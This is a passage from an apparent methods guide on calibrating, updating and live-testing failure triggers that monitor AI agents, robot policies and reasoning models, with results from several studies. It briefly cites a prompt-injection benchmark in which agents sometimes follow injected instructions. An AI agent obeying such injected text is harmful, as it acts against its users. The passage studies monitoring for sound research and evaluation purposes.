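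The simplest remedy is to draw one attempt per question at random, before looking at the outcomes. At a 30% failure rate, about 70 of the 100 drawn attempts will be good, which is enough to certify a 5% limit with the largest of the 70 maxima as the threshold. Certifying a 1% limit would take about 430 development questions. The developer can repeat the draw to see how much the threshold varies, but should keep the threshold from the first draw, since picking a favourable draw would invalidate the guarantee.

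Another option is to take the highest score over all good attempts at a question. This bounds a different rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in up to eight attempts. Gao does this with ten attempts per case. This bound suits a system that retries its tasks but is too strict for one that runs each task once.

Both kinds of guarantee also depend on how the new samples relate to the old ones. The conformal argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the development samples and the new one is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable. The high-confidence bound requires independence, a stronger condition, because it multiplies the samples' probabilities. Neither guarantee applies once the model version or the mix of questions changes.

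Gao's results include a case where this probably happened. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with prompt injections, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow the injected instructions. The threshold came from 100 cases with a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, and the upper bound on that rate was 8.9%. The monitor then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but AgentDojo builds them by pairing user tasks with injected instructions, so some may share a task and the true probability may be higher.

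A bound on false alarms doesn't guarantee any detections. A second version of the monitor had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at its threshold for the 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the instructions at least once.

### Guarantees that hold at every step

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tests both kinds of guarantee for a single frozen threshold on a verifier's score. Its on-average version picks the most sensitive threshold for which

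n/(n + 1) × (observed false-alarm rate) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 good samples and α = 5%, this rule allows four false alarms among them, which is the same as firing above the 96th-smallest value. The high-confidence version requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to stay below α. Both versions assume that the calibration attempts are exchangeable with those seen in deployment. On mathematics problems solved by two language models, both guarantees held.

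The paper compares them with *E-valuator*, which rests on a different idea. At each step, *E-valuator* estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing attempt than in a successful one. In a successful attempt, the true ratio M_t behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game that starts with 1 unit. Such a gambler rarely gets rich, and Ville's inequality makes this precise:

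P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some step) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the trigger fires when the ratio reaches 20. The bound covers all steps together, however long the attempt runs. But the developer has to estimate the ratio from data, and the bound can fail if the estimate is wrong. On the weaker of the two models, which solved 26% of the problems, this version's error rate exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%. A second version of *E-valuator*, which takes its threshold from additional calibration data, stayed within them.

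The *E-valuator* monitors caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds but caught them later. The thresholds fired about halfway through on average. This timing comparison is not quite fair because each monitor's delay is averaged only over the failures it caught, so a monitor that also catches the late, difficult ones will look slower. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. Near a 30% false-alarm limit, monitors that used a trained step-by-step verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, compared with about half for those that used the model's own token probabilities.

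The developer can use the same calibration to limit missed failures instead, by counting failing samples. According to the paper, no existing monitor for language models was known to offer that guarantee. This leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled, and it was high when the limit on misses was strict.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, apply betting to the decision to stop a coding agent. A learned set of rules gives a 1 after each step that shows signs of trouble, such as repeated failed actions, and a 0 otherwise. The evidence for stopping starts at 1. A step with signal X multiplies it by

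exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)),

where p is a reference level that lies between the usual share of 1s in successful and in failing runs, and λ is the size of the bet. With the values from the experiment, p = 0.78 and λ = 0.328, a 1 multiplies the evidence by 1.066 and a 0 multiplies it by 0.768. The system stops the run when the evidence reaches 100. A run with a 1 at every step gets there at step 73, and each 0 cancels about four 1s. A trigger like this can end hopeless runs that might otherwise last 500 steps, but it is far too slow to prevent a single harmful action.

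The figure of 100 corresponds to α = 1%, which covers only the part of the false-alarm risk that comes from the betting. The rest of this risk arises because a successful run may have an unusually high share of 1s, and because the rules may fit the training runs better than new ones. Chen and colleagues bound this second part by assuming that runs are exchangeable within the successful group and within the failing group, and that leaving out one training run changes the monitor's behaviour little. These assumptions let them learn the rules and calibrate them on the same runs. The experiment had only 34 successful training runs, so even with perfectly stable rules, the paper's simplified bound on the second part is about 36% at 95% confidence.

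The experiment used 300 bug-fixing tasks from a public benchmark, 180 for learning and 120 for testing. The frozen monitor stopped 1 of 34 successful runs in training and 3 of 22 in testing, a test error rate of 13.6% with a 95% interval from about 3% to 35%. It also stopped 29 of the 98 failing test runs and saved 34% of the tokens. Of the runs it let finish, 21.6% were correct, compared with 18.3% without the monitor. But the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, so a user who cares more about solving tasks than about saving tokens would be worse off.

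### Updating with past feedback only

None of these guarantees holds for a frozen threshold once the inputs have changed. The protocol allows a developer to update the threshold, even using the outcomes of earlier test attempts, as long as each update uses only feedback that has already arrived.

In a replay, the developer therefore processes the test attempts in chronological order and records each decision before using its outcome. As with any other setting, the developer has to fix the update rule, including its step size and starting value, on development data. In the running example, the developer should also hold back a question's outcomes until the trigger has scored all eight attempts. If the outcome of the first attempt updates the trigger before the second, the second is no longer an attempt at a new question. Holding them back matters most if the update changes the score as well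 as the threshold.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) updates a threshold for releasing a model's answers and limits the share of released answers that are wrong. For a trigger, the equivalent is the failure rate among attempts on which it does not fire. In the running example this rate is 144 of 900, or 16%, and a limit on false alarms does not control it.

Their method runs a separate bet for each of 15 candidate thresholds. When a candidate would have released an answer, its evidence changes by the factor

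1 − λ(w − α),

where w is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and the method sets λ from the candidate's past results. Once the evidence is high enough, the candidate is certified, and the system uses the most permissive certified threshold. Until there is one, it releases nothing. Certification is slow when α is small. With an overall error probability of 5% for false certification and for the risk bound alike, a candidate with a perfect record would need about 2,300 answers to be certified at α = 5%, but only a little over 100 at α = 20%. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data.

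The method doesn't require exchangeability, so the model can be retrained between rounds. It assumes that a stricter threshold is never riskier, that a safe threshold stays safe until the method next resets, and that a program can check every answer correctly. Under these assumptions, there is a high probability that the share of wrong answers stays below α plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers, so the share may be well above α early on.

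In 480 replayed streams from eight benchmarks, the method's error rate never exceeded α. In five further tests, the model was retrained as it worked, and the method again had no violations in 100 replications while releasing at least half of the answers. The replications reuse 10,300 generated answers in shuffled order, so they are not 100 separate deployments, and the shuffling may have removed some of the drift. Khosravi and Huo also tried 16 deliberately difficult orderings and found no violations, but in nine of them the method released no answers. The paper's own table therefore contradicts the abstract's claim that the method avoids refusing in every setting.

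### A monitor that keeps learning

Updating the threshold can restore a false-alarm rate, but if failing attempts no longer score higher than successful ones, the score itself has to change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) updates both the threshold and the score of a monitor, a small neural network that predicts whether a robot will fail at its task. After each run, the method refits only the network's last layer to the outcomes so far, and keeps it close to the original layer while there are few outcomes.

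The threshold moves only after successful runs, since an alarm can be false only in those:

θ ← θ + η(a − α),

where a is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so nine quiet successes balance one false alarm. The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Scores lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the threshold within a range of width 1 + η. After N successes, the false-alarm rate can therefore differ from α by at most

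(1 + η) / (ηN),

which is 21/N here. This holds under any drift and for any score, even a random one, so it implies nothing about detection. It is also of little use early on, because 100 successes give a margin of 21 points and 1,000 give 2.1. Even later, false alarms may bunch together under one condition, since the bound applies to the total.

Jadhav and colleagues compared the updated score with the score from the same monitor left frozen. In the simulations, the lighting, objects, camera or wear changed without notice. In the recordings of real robots, the task and the version of the control model changed. The AUC below compares runs only with other runs of the same task.

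| Test | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks (main test) | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 |
| Seven other kinds of disturbance | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Spatial tasks, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.752 |
| Spatial tasks, retrained control model | 0.663 | 0.656 |
| Real robots, average of four control models | 0.536 | 0.656 |

The gain on the main test is uncertain, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.063. The gain on real robots is larger and clearer, though a score of 0.656 still indicates weak prediction. The frozen monitor was also at a particular disadvantage there, because after each switch its inputs were the internal features of a network it had never been fitted to. A more informative, though exploratory, comparison is with a monitor refitted from scratch at the moment of the switch, which reached 0.613. In simulation, the false-alarm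 rate stayed near its 10% target except when lighting and objects changed together.

### Labels that are late, missing or chosen

Slow feedback delays any update's response to a change. Suppose each outcome arrives 500 good attempts later, and a change in the inputs raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. The trigger will interrupt about 75 extra good attempts before the first label reflecting the change arrives, just as a frozen trigger would. A replay has to reproduce this delay, or the updated trigger will seem to react sooner than it could. Khosravi and Huo's method can hold late labels in a queue. It can also work with labels for a random fraction of the answers, but labeling only one in ten makes the limit on the expected time to certification ten times longer.

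Missing labels are a worse problem for a trigger, because its own intervention removes them. When a check interrupts an attempt that then succeeds, nobody knows whether the check rescued it or the alarm was false. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this problem because the monitor did not intervene in their recorded runs. Khosravi and Huo also avoid it, because they can still verify an answer that the system has withheld.

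Applying the robot monitor's threshold rule to a live trigger would go wrong in one of two ways. If the developer counts every success after a check as a false alarm, each failure that the check prevents raises the threshold, and a trigger with an effective check gradually stops firing. If the developer leaves out all the attempts that had a check, the only ones left are successes where the trigger didn't fire. Each of these lowers the threshold by 0.005, so 100 of them take it from 0.7 to 0.2, and it keeps falling.

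One remedy is to skip the check at random in, say, a tenth of the cases where the trigger fires, and to count each skipped case ten times. In the running example, the developer would skip the check in 30 of the 300 attempts where the trigger fired. About eight would be good attempts that reveal a false alarm, and about 22 would be failing attempts that go unchecked. The weights also make the updates erratic, since a false alarm counted ten times would raise the threshold by 0.45, so the developer needs a much smaller step size. Where skipping a check would be dangerous, the developer can continue a copy of the attempt in a simulator without the check, if the task allows that.

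Developers can also request labels, but they must then exclude the labelled inputs from the reported result. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that can be adapted to each incoming batch. Its method, PORTAL, requests a few labels per batch to choose between the unchanged classifier and adapted versions. In its main form, PORTAL divides each batch into images whose labels it may request and images that count towards the result, and it fixes every version's predictions before any label arrives. In an earlier experiment with 816 batches, always using one particular adaptation lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. Using three labels per batch to choose a version raised accuracy over the unchanged classifier by 2.26 points when the labelled images were counted and by 1.79 points when they were excluded. About a fifth of the apparent gain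 came from images whose labels had been used to make the choice.

More labels don't help if they come from the wrong cases. Suppose one option is better by Δ, but the labelled cases shift the comparison by b. After m labels, the chance of choosing the worse option is roughly

Φ(−√m (Δ + b) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of a single comparison. With Δ = 2 points, b = −3 and σ = 50, the chance is 58% after 100 labels and 98% after 10,000. A trigger that learns only from attempts that users complained about could become confidently wrong in this way.

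### Frozen or updated

A frozen trigger is easier to defend because the developer tested the same rule that is in use. Updating also helps little when conditions are stable. On one set of corrupted images, Zhang and colleagues found that a single fixed adaptation reached 79.65% accuracy, slightly more than the 79.26% of a method that chose for each batch. On another set, where photographs and drawings arrived grouped by class, the same fixed adaptation reached only 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged classifier and 51.28% for the method that chose for each batch. Updating is therefore most useful when conditions change in ways that affect the score and enough unbiased outcomes arrive in time to guide the update.

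Even with a frozen trigger, the developer needs some outcomes after deployment to check whether the false-alarm rate still holds. Suppose the developer audits 200 good attempts and finds 20 false alarms. If the true rate were 5%, 20 or more would occur by chance in less than 0.5% of such audits. But a conformal threshold set on 100 good samples may have had a true rate of 8% from the start, in which case 20 false alarms would not be unusual. A small development set therefore makes the original rate uncertain and later drift harder to recognise.

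Recalibrating on a schedule is an option between the two. For example, the developer could collect new labelled attempts without interventions every month, set a new threshold and freeze it until the next month. Each threshold has its own sample-size calculation and its own guarantee, which holds if conditions stay the same within the month. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the developer needs at least 59 good samples each month, or about 85 questions at the running example's failure rate.

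## Testing the trigger with the intervention switched on

A limit on false alarms controls how many good attempts the trigger interrupts, but not what happens to those attempts afterwards. To measure that, the developer needs a live evaluation that compares the system with the intervention switched on to the same system without it.

### What a replay leaves out

Suppose the trigger fires at steps 12, 20 and 31 of a recorded attempt. In a live run, the check after step 12 would change the rest of the attempt, including the scores, so the recorded alarms at steps 20 and 31 don't show how often a live trigger would fire after step 12.

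The alarm at step 12 is valid, but we can't tell from the recording whether acting on it would improve the result. It may come too late to help, or the check may lead the model to change a sound step. That change does little harm if the attempt was going to fail anyway, but otherwise it can make a correct final answer wrong.

A replay can also make an intervention look more harmful than it is. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop vision-language models from describing objects that aren't in the image. As the model names each object, a small classifier estimates the risk that the object isn't there. If the risk is above a threshold, the system goes back to the text before the object, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. They set the threshold on separate images so that 90% of correct mentions would pass, so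 a replay would predict the loss of about a tenth of them. In live captions on another benchmark, the rate of invented objects fell by 43.6%, while coverage of real objects stayed at 99.6% of its original level. Coverage may have held up because the model named other real objects in the rewritten text, or because the threshold flagged fewer correct mentions on the new images.

### The break-even rule

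Take the attempts in which the trigger fires, and let p be the share that would fail if left alone. The intervention rescues a share r of these failing attempts and damages a share d of the others. For each attempt in which the trigger fires, the expected change in the number of successes is

g = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d).

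If an intervention is as likely to damage a good attempt as to rescue a failing one, the break-even point is 50%. If it never damages a good attempt, any p above zero is enough.

In the running example, the model gets 70% of the 1,200 test attempts right. Suppose a weaker trigger than the earlier one fires in 240 attempts, 150 of which would fail without the check. If the check rescues 40% of failing attempts and damages 20% of good ones, it produces 60 rescues and 18 damages, a net gain of 42 attempts, or 3.5 points. Here p is 150/240, or 62.5%, well above the break-even point of 0.2/0.6, or 33%. The table compares this trigger with other ways of choosing attempts, assuming the same r and d for each.

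| Who gets a check | Attempts checked | Rescues | Damages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every attempt | 1,200 | 144 | 168 | −2.0 points |
| Randomly chosen attempts | 240 | 28.8 | 33.6 | −0.4 points |
| Attempts chosen by the trigger | 240 | 60 | 18 | +3.5 points |
| Every failing attempt (oracle) | 360 | 144 | 0 | +12.0 points |

Random checks lose 0.4 points because only 30% of randomly chosen attempts would fail, just under the break-even point. The trigger gains 3.5 points, so its choice of attempts adds 3.9 points over random checks. An oracle limited to 240 checks would gain 8 points.

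If each intervention also uses resources worth c successes, the condition becomes p > (d + c)/(r + d). With c = 0.05, so that 20 checks use resources worth one success, the break-even point rises to 42%. This condition also applies to any group of attempts that a lower threshold would add. If only 25% of the added attempts would fail, checking them does harm, even if the trigger as a whole still shows a gain.

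*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives the same inequality but counts over all tasks, including those in which the trigger never fires. With its definitions, p in the example is 30%, r is 60/360 (16.7%) and d is 18/840 (2.1%). The break-even point becomes 11%, but the conclusion is the same. Mixing the two sets of definitions, by comparing the overall failure rate of 30% with the break-even point of 33%, would wrongly suggest that the trigger does harm, because that comparison describes random checks.

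### Running attempts in pairs

An ordinary run shows the outcome with the check or without it, but not both. The developer can see both outcomes by saving the system's state when the trigger first fires and continuing from it twice, once with the check and once without. Attempts in which the trigger never fires need only one run. If the 240 alarms come at step 16 on average, the second continuations add 240 × 24 = 5,760 steps, or 12% of the 48,000 steps in the test.

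Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, used this design for agents that run on a language model compressed by rounding its weights to 4 bits and can call the full-precision version for help. Their saved state contains the message history, the databases the agent works on, and the step and error budgets it has already used. To check that restoring a state didn't change anything, they repeated the agent's original action from 924 restored states, and every run ended as it had before.

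The two continuations must also match the intervention that the system will use. In one exploratory setting, with an 8-billion-parameter model rounded to 3 bits, borrowing a single action from the full-precision model lowered success by 0.4 points. Letting the full-precision model take that action and finish the task raised success by 18.4 points. Each of these tests allowed one intervention per task. If a trigger can fire repeatedly, the developer has to leave it switched on in the continuation with the check, so that the result includes any further checks.

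When the model samples its words at random, one pair of continuations can mislead. Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of success from step 12, with or without the check. In 24% of such pairs, only the continuation with the check succeeds, which looks like a rescue. Another 24% look like damage. The developer can sample several continuations of each kind and compare their success rates:

gain for attempt i = (share that succeed with the check) − (share that succeed without it).

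g is the average of these gains over the attempts in which the trigger fired. Extra continuations reduce the noise within an attempt, but they don't add new questions.

When a system can't save its state midway, the developer starts both runs from the same initial conditions and random seed. The seed may not control all the randomness, however. In a robot study described below, the seed fixed the scene but not the robot's random choices. For 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task, three runs with the same seed included both successes and failures.

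Both versions should also have the same budget, including the trigger's computation, the checks and any extra steps they cause. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a model solve 500 competition-style mathematics problems, then let a classifier decide which answers the model should verify and possibly revise.

| Policy | Accuracy | Right answers made wrong | Tokens per problem |
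|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | – | 4,313 |
| Verify every answer | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Verify selected answers | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| First attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | – | 5,124 |

Verifying only selected answers more than halved the damage, but its advantage in accuracy over verifying everything was not statistically significant. Many first attempts had run out of tokens, and a higher token limit achieved almost the same accuracy as selective verification with 28% fewer tokens. Without the last row, verification would seem to have added 17 points.

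### What to compare the trigger with

A comparison with no intervention shows whether the whole system helps, but the developer needs further controls to find out which part helps.

| Control | What the developer runs | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The system alone | Whether the trigger and intervention help together |
| Always | The intervention in every attempt | Whether selecting attempts is worth the trouble |
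| Timer | The intervention at a fixed step | Whether the score adds anything to a clock |
| Matched random | The same number of interventions at random | What the trigger's choice of points adds |
| Placebo | A plain re-run, or an intervention with no useful content | How many outcomes change anyway |
| Oracle | The intervention only in attempts that would fail | How much a better trigger could gain |

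A random control should match the trigger's interventions in timing as well as number. If the trigger mostly fires early and the random interventions are spread evenly across steps, the comparison mixes the choice of attempt with the choice of step. The developer can test the choice of attempt alone by assigning the trigger's firing steps to randomly chosen attempts, and the timing alone by intervening at random steps within the attempts the trigger chose.

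Lyu and colleagues show why tests on agents also need a placebo. When they replaced one action of the compressed model with the full-precision model's action, 15.5% to 20.9% of outcomes changed, depending on the configuration, but rescues and damages were nearly equal in number. About as many outcomes changed when the replacement came from another model compressed to 4 bits. Some outcomes changed even when the researchers only reordered the arguments of a tool call, which has no effect on what the tool does. A large number of rescues is therefore weak evidence that the extra precision helped.

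### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict from each step of an agent's attempt whether the attempt would fail. Its AUC was 0.94 on 21 held-out tasks. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback), or left the action in place and added a warning. They tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, allowing up to three interventions in an attempt of up to 15 actions.

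The table gives success rates for three agents, named after the language models they run on. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA is the set of assistant questions mentioned earlier, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Range over the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
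| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 9–14% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 23–31% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 12–17% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Interventions never helped on the first two benchmarks, and they lowered MiniMax's score by at least 26 points on each. On ALFWorld, where almost every attempt fails, they raised Qwen's score by up to 2.8 points.

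Every attempt that an intervention spoiled would otherwise have succeeded within the agent's first two steps. In one case, Qwen immediately identified the actor from the series "Roseanne" who appears in the film "Scream 2". The critic intervened, so Qwen started a search. The critic then flagged the search too, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of attempts with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

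In controls with Qwen on HotPotQA, the critic's choice of when to intervene seemed to add little. The success rate was 49.0% with random interventions at the critic's rate and 51.0% with the critic. Intervening only after step 5 gave 53.0%, and the best of six thresholds for the critic gave 54.0%. All are below the 57.0% without intervention. Differences of two or three points mean little on 100 questions, and the same critic at the same threshold scored 54.7% in the paper's main results. With perfect knowledge of which attempts would fail, rollback would have reached 64.7%.

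Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to interventions matters more than the critic's accuracy. Comparing two of the agents supports this. Without calibration, GLM and MiniMax received similar numbers of interventions per task (2.50 and 2.78), but rollback left GLM's success on HotPotQA unchanged and lowered MiniMax's by 26 points.

But the critic was less accurate in use than its AUC suggests. In one run of 100 questions, Qwen would have answered 58 correctly without help. Three or more interventions occurred on 78 questions, so they must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 good attempts. The run had 7 rescues and 11 damages, so r was 7/42, d was 11/58 and the break-even point was 53%, above the failure rate of 42%. A stricter rule for whole attempts would have changed those numbers, however the agent reacted to each intervention.

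Some of the rescues may also have been luck, which the study can't rule out because it didn't test a plain re-run as a placebo. It does report that choosing the better of two ordinary runs would raise Qwen's success rate by 11 percentage points. This means a second run succeeds on 11 of every 43 failed questions, or about 26%, while the oracle result implies that rollback rescued only about 18%.

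To avoid such losses, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, 89% of attempts failed, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even point of 82%, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. However, the percentages match 150 runs (three for each of 50 tasks) with only 16 successes, nine of which the intervention damaged. With so few successes, d could easily be 30% or 80%. The pilot was also a poor guide to the size of the gain. Rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot, but in the full test of 202 tasks it gained only 1.1 points with calibration and 2.1 without.

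Their advice to avoid early interventions may not apply everywhere either. On ALFWorld, waiting until after step 5 removed Qwen's gain completely.

### A scripted retreat that rivalled a learned corrector

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, included the placebo. They used a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and left its weights unchanged. A monitor checked whether the simulated arm had stalled. If it had, a small neural network took control for 40 time steps and then returned control to the policy. They had trained this corrector on rescues planned by a program with full access to the simulator.

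The evaluation covered four tasks, each with 324 starting scenes and three repeats. Every repeat had one run with the correction and one without, and additional runs without the correction served as a placebo. The correction clearly helped on only one task, hitting a block with a hammer, where success rose by 13.5 percentage points from 54.0% (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). The changes on the other three tasks were +0.6, +2.3 and −0.8 points, none distinguishable from zero.

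| Second run of the hammer task | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 63.5% | 29.1% | +13.5 points |
| Plain re-run | 43.2% | 36.8% | 0 |

About two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened without any correction. The net gain is unaffected, because the placebo, a plain re-run, turns as many successes into failures as failures into successes. The correction's damage rate was 29.1%, while a plain re-run loses 36.8% of the successes. The gain therefore came from spoiling fewer successes than chance would, as well as from rescuing more failures.

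Sheng and colleagues then replaced parts of the system with simpler ones.

| Intervention on the hammer task | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Pause, or one fixed movement | less than 2 points either way |
| Monitor and learned corrector | +13.5 points |
| Monitor and scripted retreat | +14.9 points |
| Timer and scripted retreat | +15.3 points |
| Planner with full access to the simulator | about −15 points |

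The scripted retreat moves the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier and then lets the policy try again. The timer fires at step 148, 1.2 times the number of steps within which three quarters of successful training runs had finished. A run still going by then is probably in trouble, so the timer helps predict failure. Pausing the arm did almost nothing, so the movement matters and not just the interruption.

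Sheng and colleagues report that they detected no difference between the simple system and the learned one, but their results don't prove that the two are equally good. Before the test, they had decided to call two systems equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lay within 5 points of zero. Of the four intervals they computed for the timer and the corrector over two rounds of testing, only one did. The retreat's result is more impressive because they had tuned the length of the takeover for the corrector but not for the retreat. The evidence comes from one policy in one simulator, and mostly from one task.

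They also ran the same policy on the same 324 pairs in eleven rounds, without changing the code, and its success rate varied by up to 14.5 points, more than the effect of the correction. A developer who compares this month's intervention with last month's baseline could find a gain or loss of that size by chance, so the intervention and the baseline should run in the same round.

The pre-deployment check had similar limits. With the first 324 pairs, it correctly picked out the hammer task and suggested that interventions would do harm on a second task, rotating an object to show its code. With all 972 pairs, that second task was almost exactly at break-even.

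The break-even rule also explains why suppressing alarms didn't help. On the hammer task, suppression helps only if more than r/(r + d) = 0.635/(0.635 + 0.291), or 68.6%, of the suppressed alarms come from runs that would succeed without help. The best classifier reached 63.3%.

Restarting may be better than any of these interventions. Judging by the re-run figures, a system that could recognise a failed run, reset the scene and try once more would gain 19.9 points. Sheng and colleagues didn't test this, and it isn't possible where the objects can't be put back.

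### Knowing where to intervene

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses an intervention with the opposite purpose, to stop a reasoning model from checking its work too often. At each paragraph break, the system adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden state that pushes the model to continue instead of rechecking. This saves tokens, but it lowers accuracy on hard problems, perhaps because some of the suppressed checks would have corrected a mistake.

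A good gate would leave those checks alone. Vitenko trained a probe to predict at each paragraph break whether a useful check, one that would turn a wrong answer into a right one, was about to start. The probe's AUC was 0.84. When it predicted a useful check, the gate switched the steering off for that break and the next three. The control switched the steering off equally often, but at random. On 400 hard mathematics problems with four attempts each, the gate's accuracy was 1.0 point lower than the control's, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +0.6. The gate also saved only 20.1% of tokens, compared with 29.5% for the control.

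One possible explanation is that useful checks are rare. Only 1.8% of the passages in which the model doubted itself turned a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a probe catches 75% of these and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. Such a probe could easily have an AUC of 0.84, but only about one in 20 of its flags would mark a useful check. The probe also learned from attempts without steering, while the gate ran in attempts where earlier steering had already changed the model's hidden states. Vitenko tested only one gate, so a better one may still be possible.

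Another of Vitenko's experiments shows that late reasoning matters. On 387 questions, the system let the model think until it had given the same provisional answer four times in a row, then continued from that same text in four ways. Compared with letting the model keep thinking, returning the settled answer at once was 13.7 points less accurate, and ending the reasoning and letting the model write out its answer was 3.9 points less accurate. Steering cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +2.7.

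A trigger can also find decisions where intervening changes the outcome without singling out those where it helps. Lyu and colleagues tested a rule that called the full-precision model when the compressed one was nearly undecided between two tokens. They chose the rule on one set of runs, froze it and applied it to 1,020 later decisions on the same tasks. Replacing the action would have rescued 38 of these cases and damaged 31. The rule found more cases with a changed outcome than random selection did, but the changes included both harm and rescues.

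At 5%, the lowest of the three intervention rates tested, the advantage in net benefit over random selection was significant on its own, but not after a Holm–Bonferroni correction. This correction allows for the greater chance of a lucky result in three tests than in one by requiring the smallest of the three p-values to be below about 0.017 instead of 0.05. Randomly selecting 5% of the 1,020 decisions would find about two rescues, so a few cases either way could change whether the result is significant.

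Both results point to a weakness in triggers that predict failure. The break-even rule treats r and d as fixed, but they can differ from one attempt to the next. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on ALFWorld that could continue, hand the task to an expert or quit, and ran all the options from the same saved prefixes. Among prefixes with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best for 46%, and quitting was best for 48% because even the expert could not complete the task. Both groups had the same high scores, so no threshold could separate them.

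Calibration doesn't solve this, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Calibrating a confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the loss from poor decisions. Zhang and colleagues kept the same features and model type but trained the model to predict the value of the outcome after a handover, rather than whether the attempt would fail. This reduced the average loss relative to the best available choice from 0.513 to 0.094.

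They then tested frozen controllers live on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of intervening | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The controller trained on results did better while making fewer handovers. Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of this came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about quitting. The advantage also depends on the intervention. In offline tests where the intervention was only a second check by the same model, the gain was small on school arithmetic and indistinguishable from zero on HotPotQA.

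### When a replay is enough

A replay is enough to measure how many attempts a trigger fires in, which attempts those are, and the step at which it first fires in each. It can also rule a trigger out. In the running example, the trigger fires in 150 failing attempts. Even if the check turned all of them into successes and did no damage, accuracy would rise by at most 12.5 points, so a developer who needs a 15-point gain can reject the trigger without a live test.

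A replay can also measure the effect of an intervention that ends the attempt, because there are no later steps for the intervention to change. The coding-agent monitor of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, stops runs that look hopeless. The recordings show how many steps this would save and which successful runs it would cut short. But if the system uses the saved steps for a new attempt, the developer has to run that attempt.

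Logged outcomes are also enough when the system makes a single decision after the attempt and the developer has recorded the result of every option. Dip and colleagues' verification system is one example. Once each problem has a first answer and a verified answer, the developer can calculate the accuracy of any rule for choosing between them from the logged results, because the rule doesn't change either answer. The results are valid only for the same model, verification prompt and token limits, and the rule's threshold still has to be chosen on other questions.

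The same approach works for a trigger that acts once in the middle of an attempt, provided the developer has run both continuations from every point where it might fire. Recording one continuation with a check from each of the 40 steps in the running example would take 780 more steps per attempt, almost 20 times the length of the attempt. If the trigger can act twice, the second decision depends on what the model wrote after the first check, so the developer needs a live run.

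## Reporting held-out results by sample

In the live test of the running example, the check rescued 60 attempts and damaged 18, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points. To judge that gain, a reader needs to know the number of questions tested, how the developer chose the threshold and how much computation the checks used.

### What the results table contains

| Entry | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
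| Samples, attempts and steps | The number of samples limits the precision of every other entry |
| The frozen threshold and how the developer chose it | The test data may have influenced the choice |
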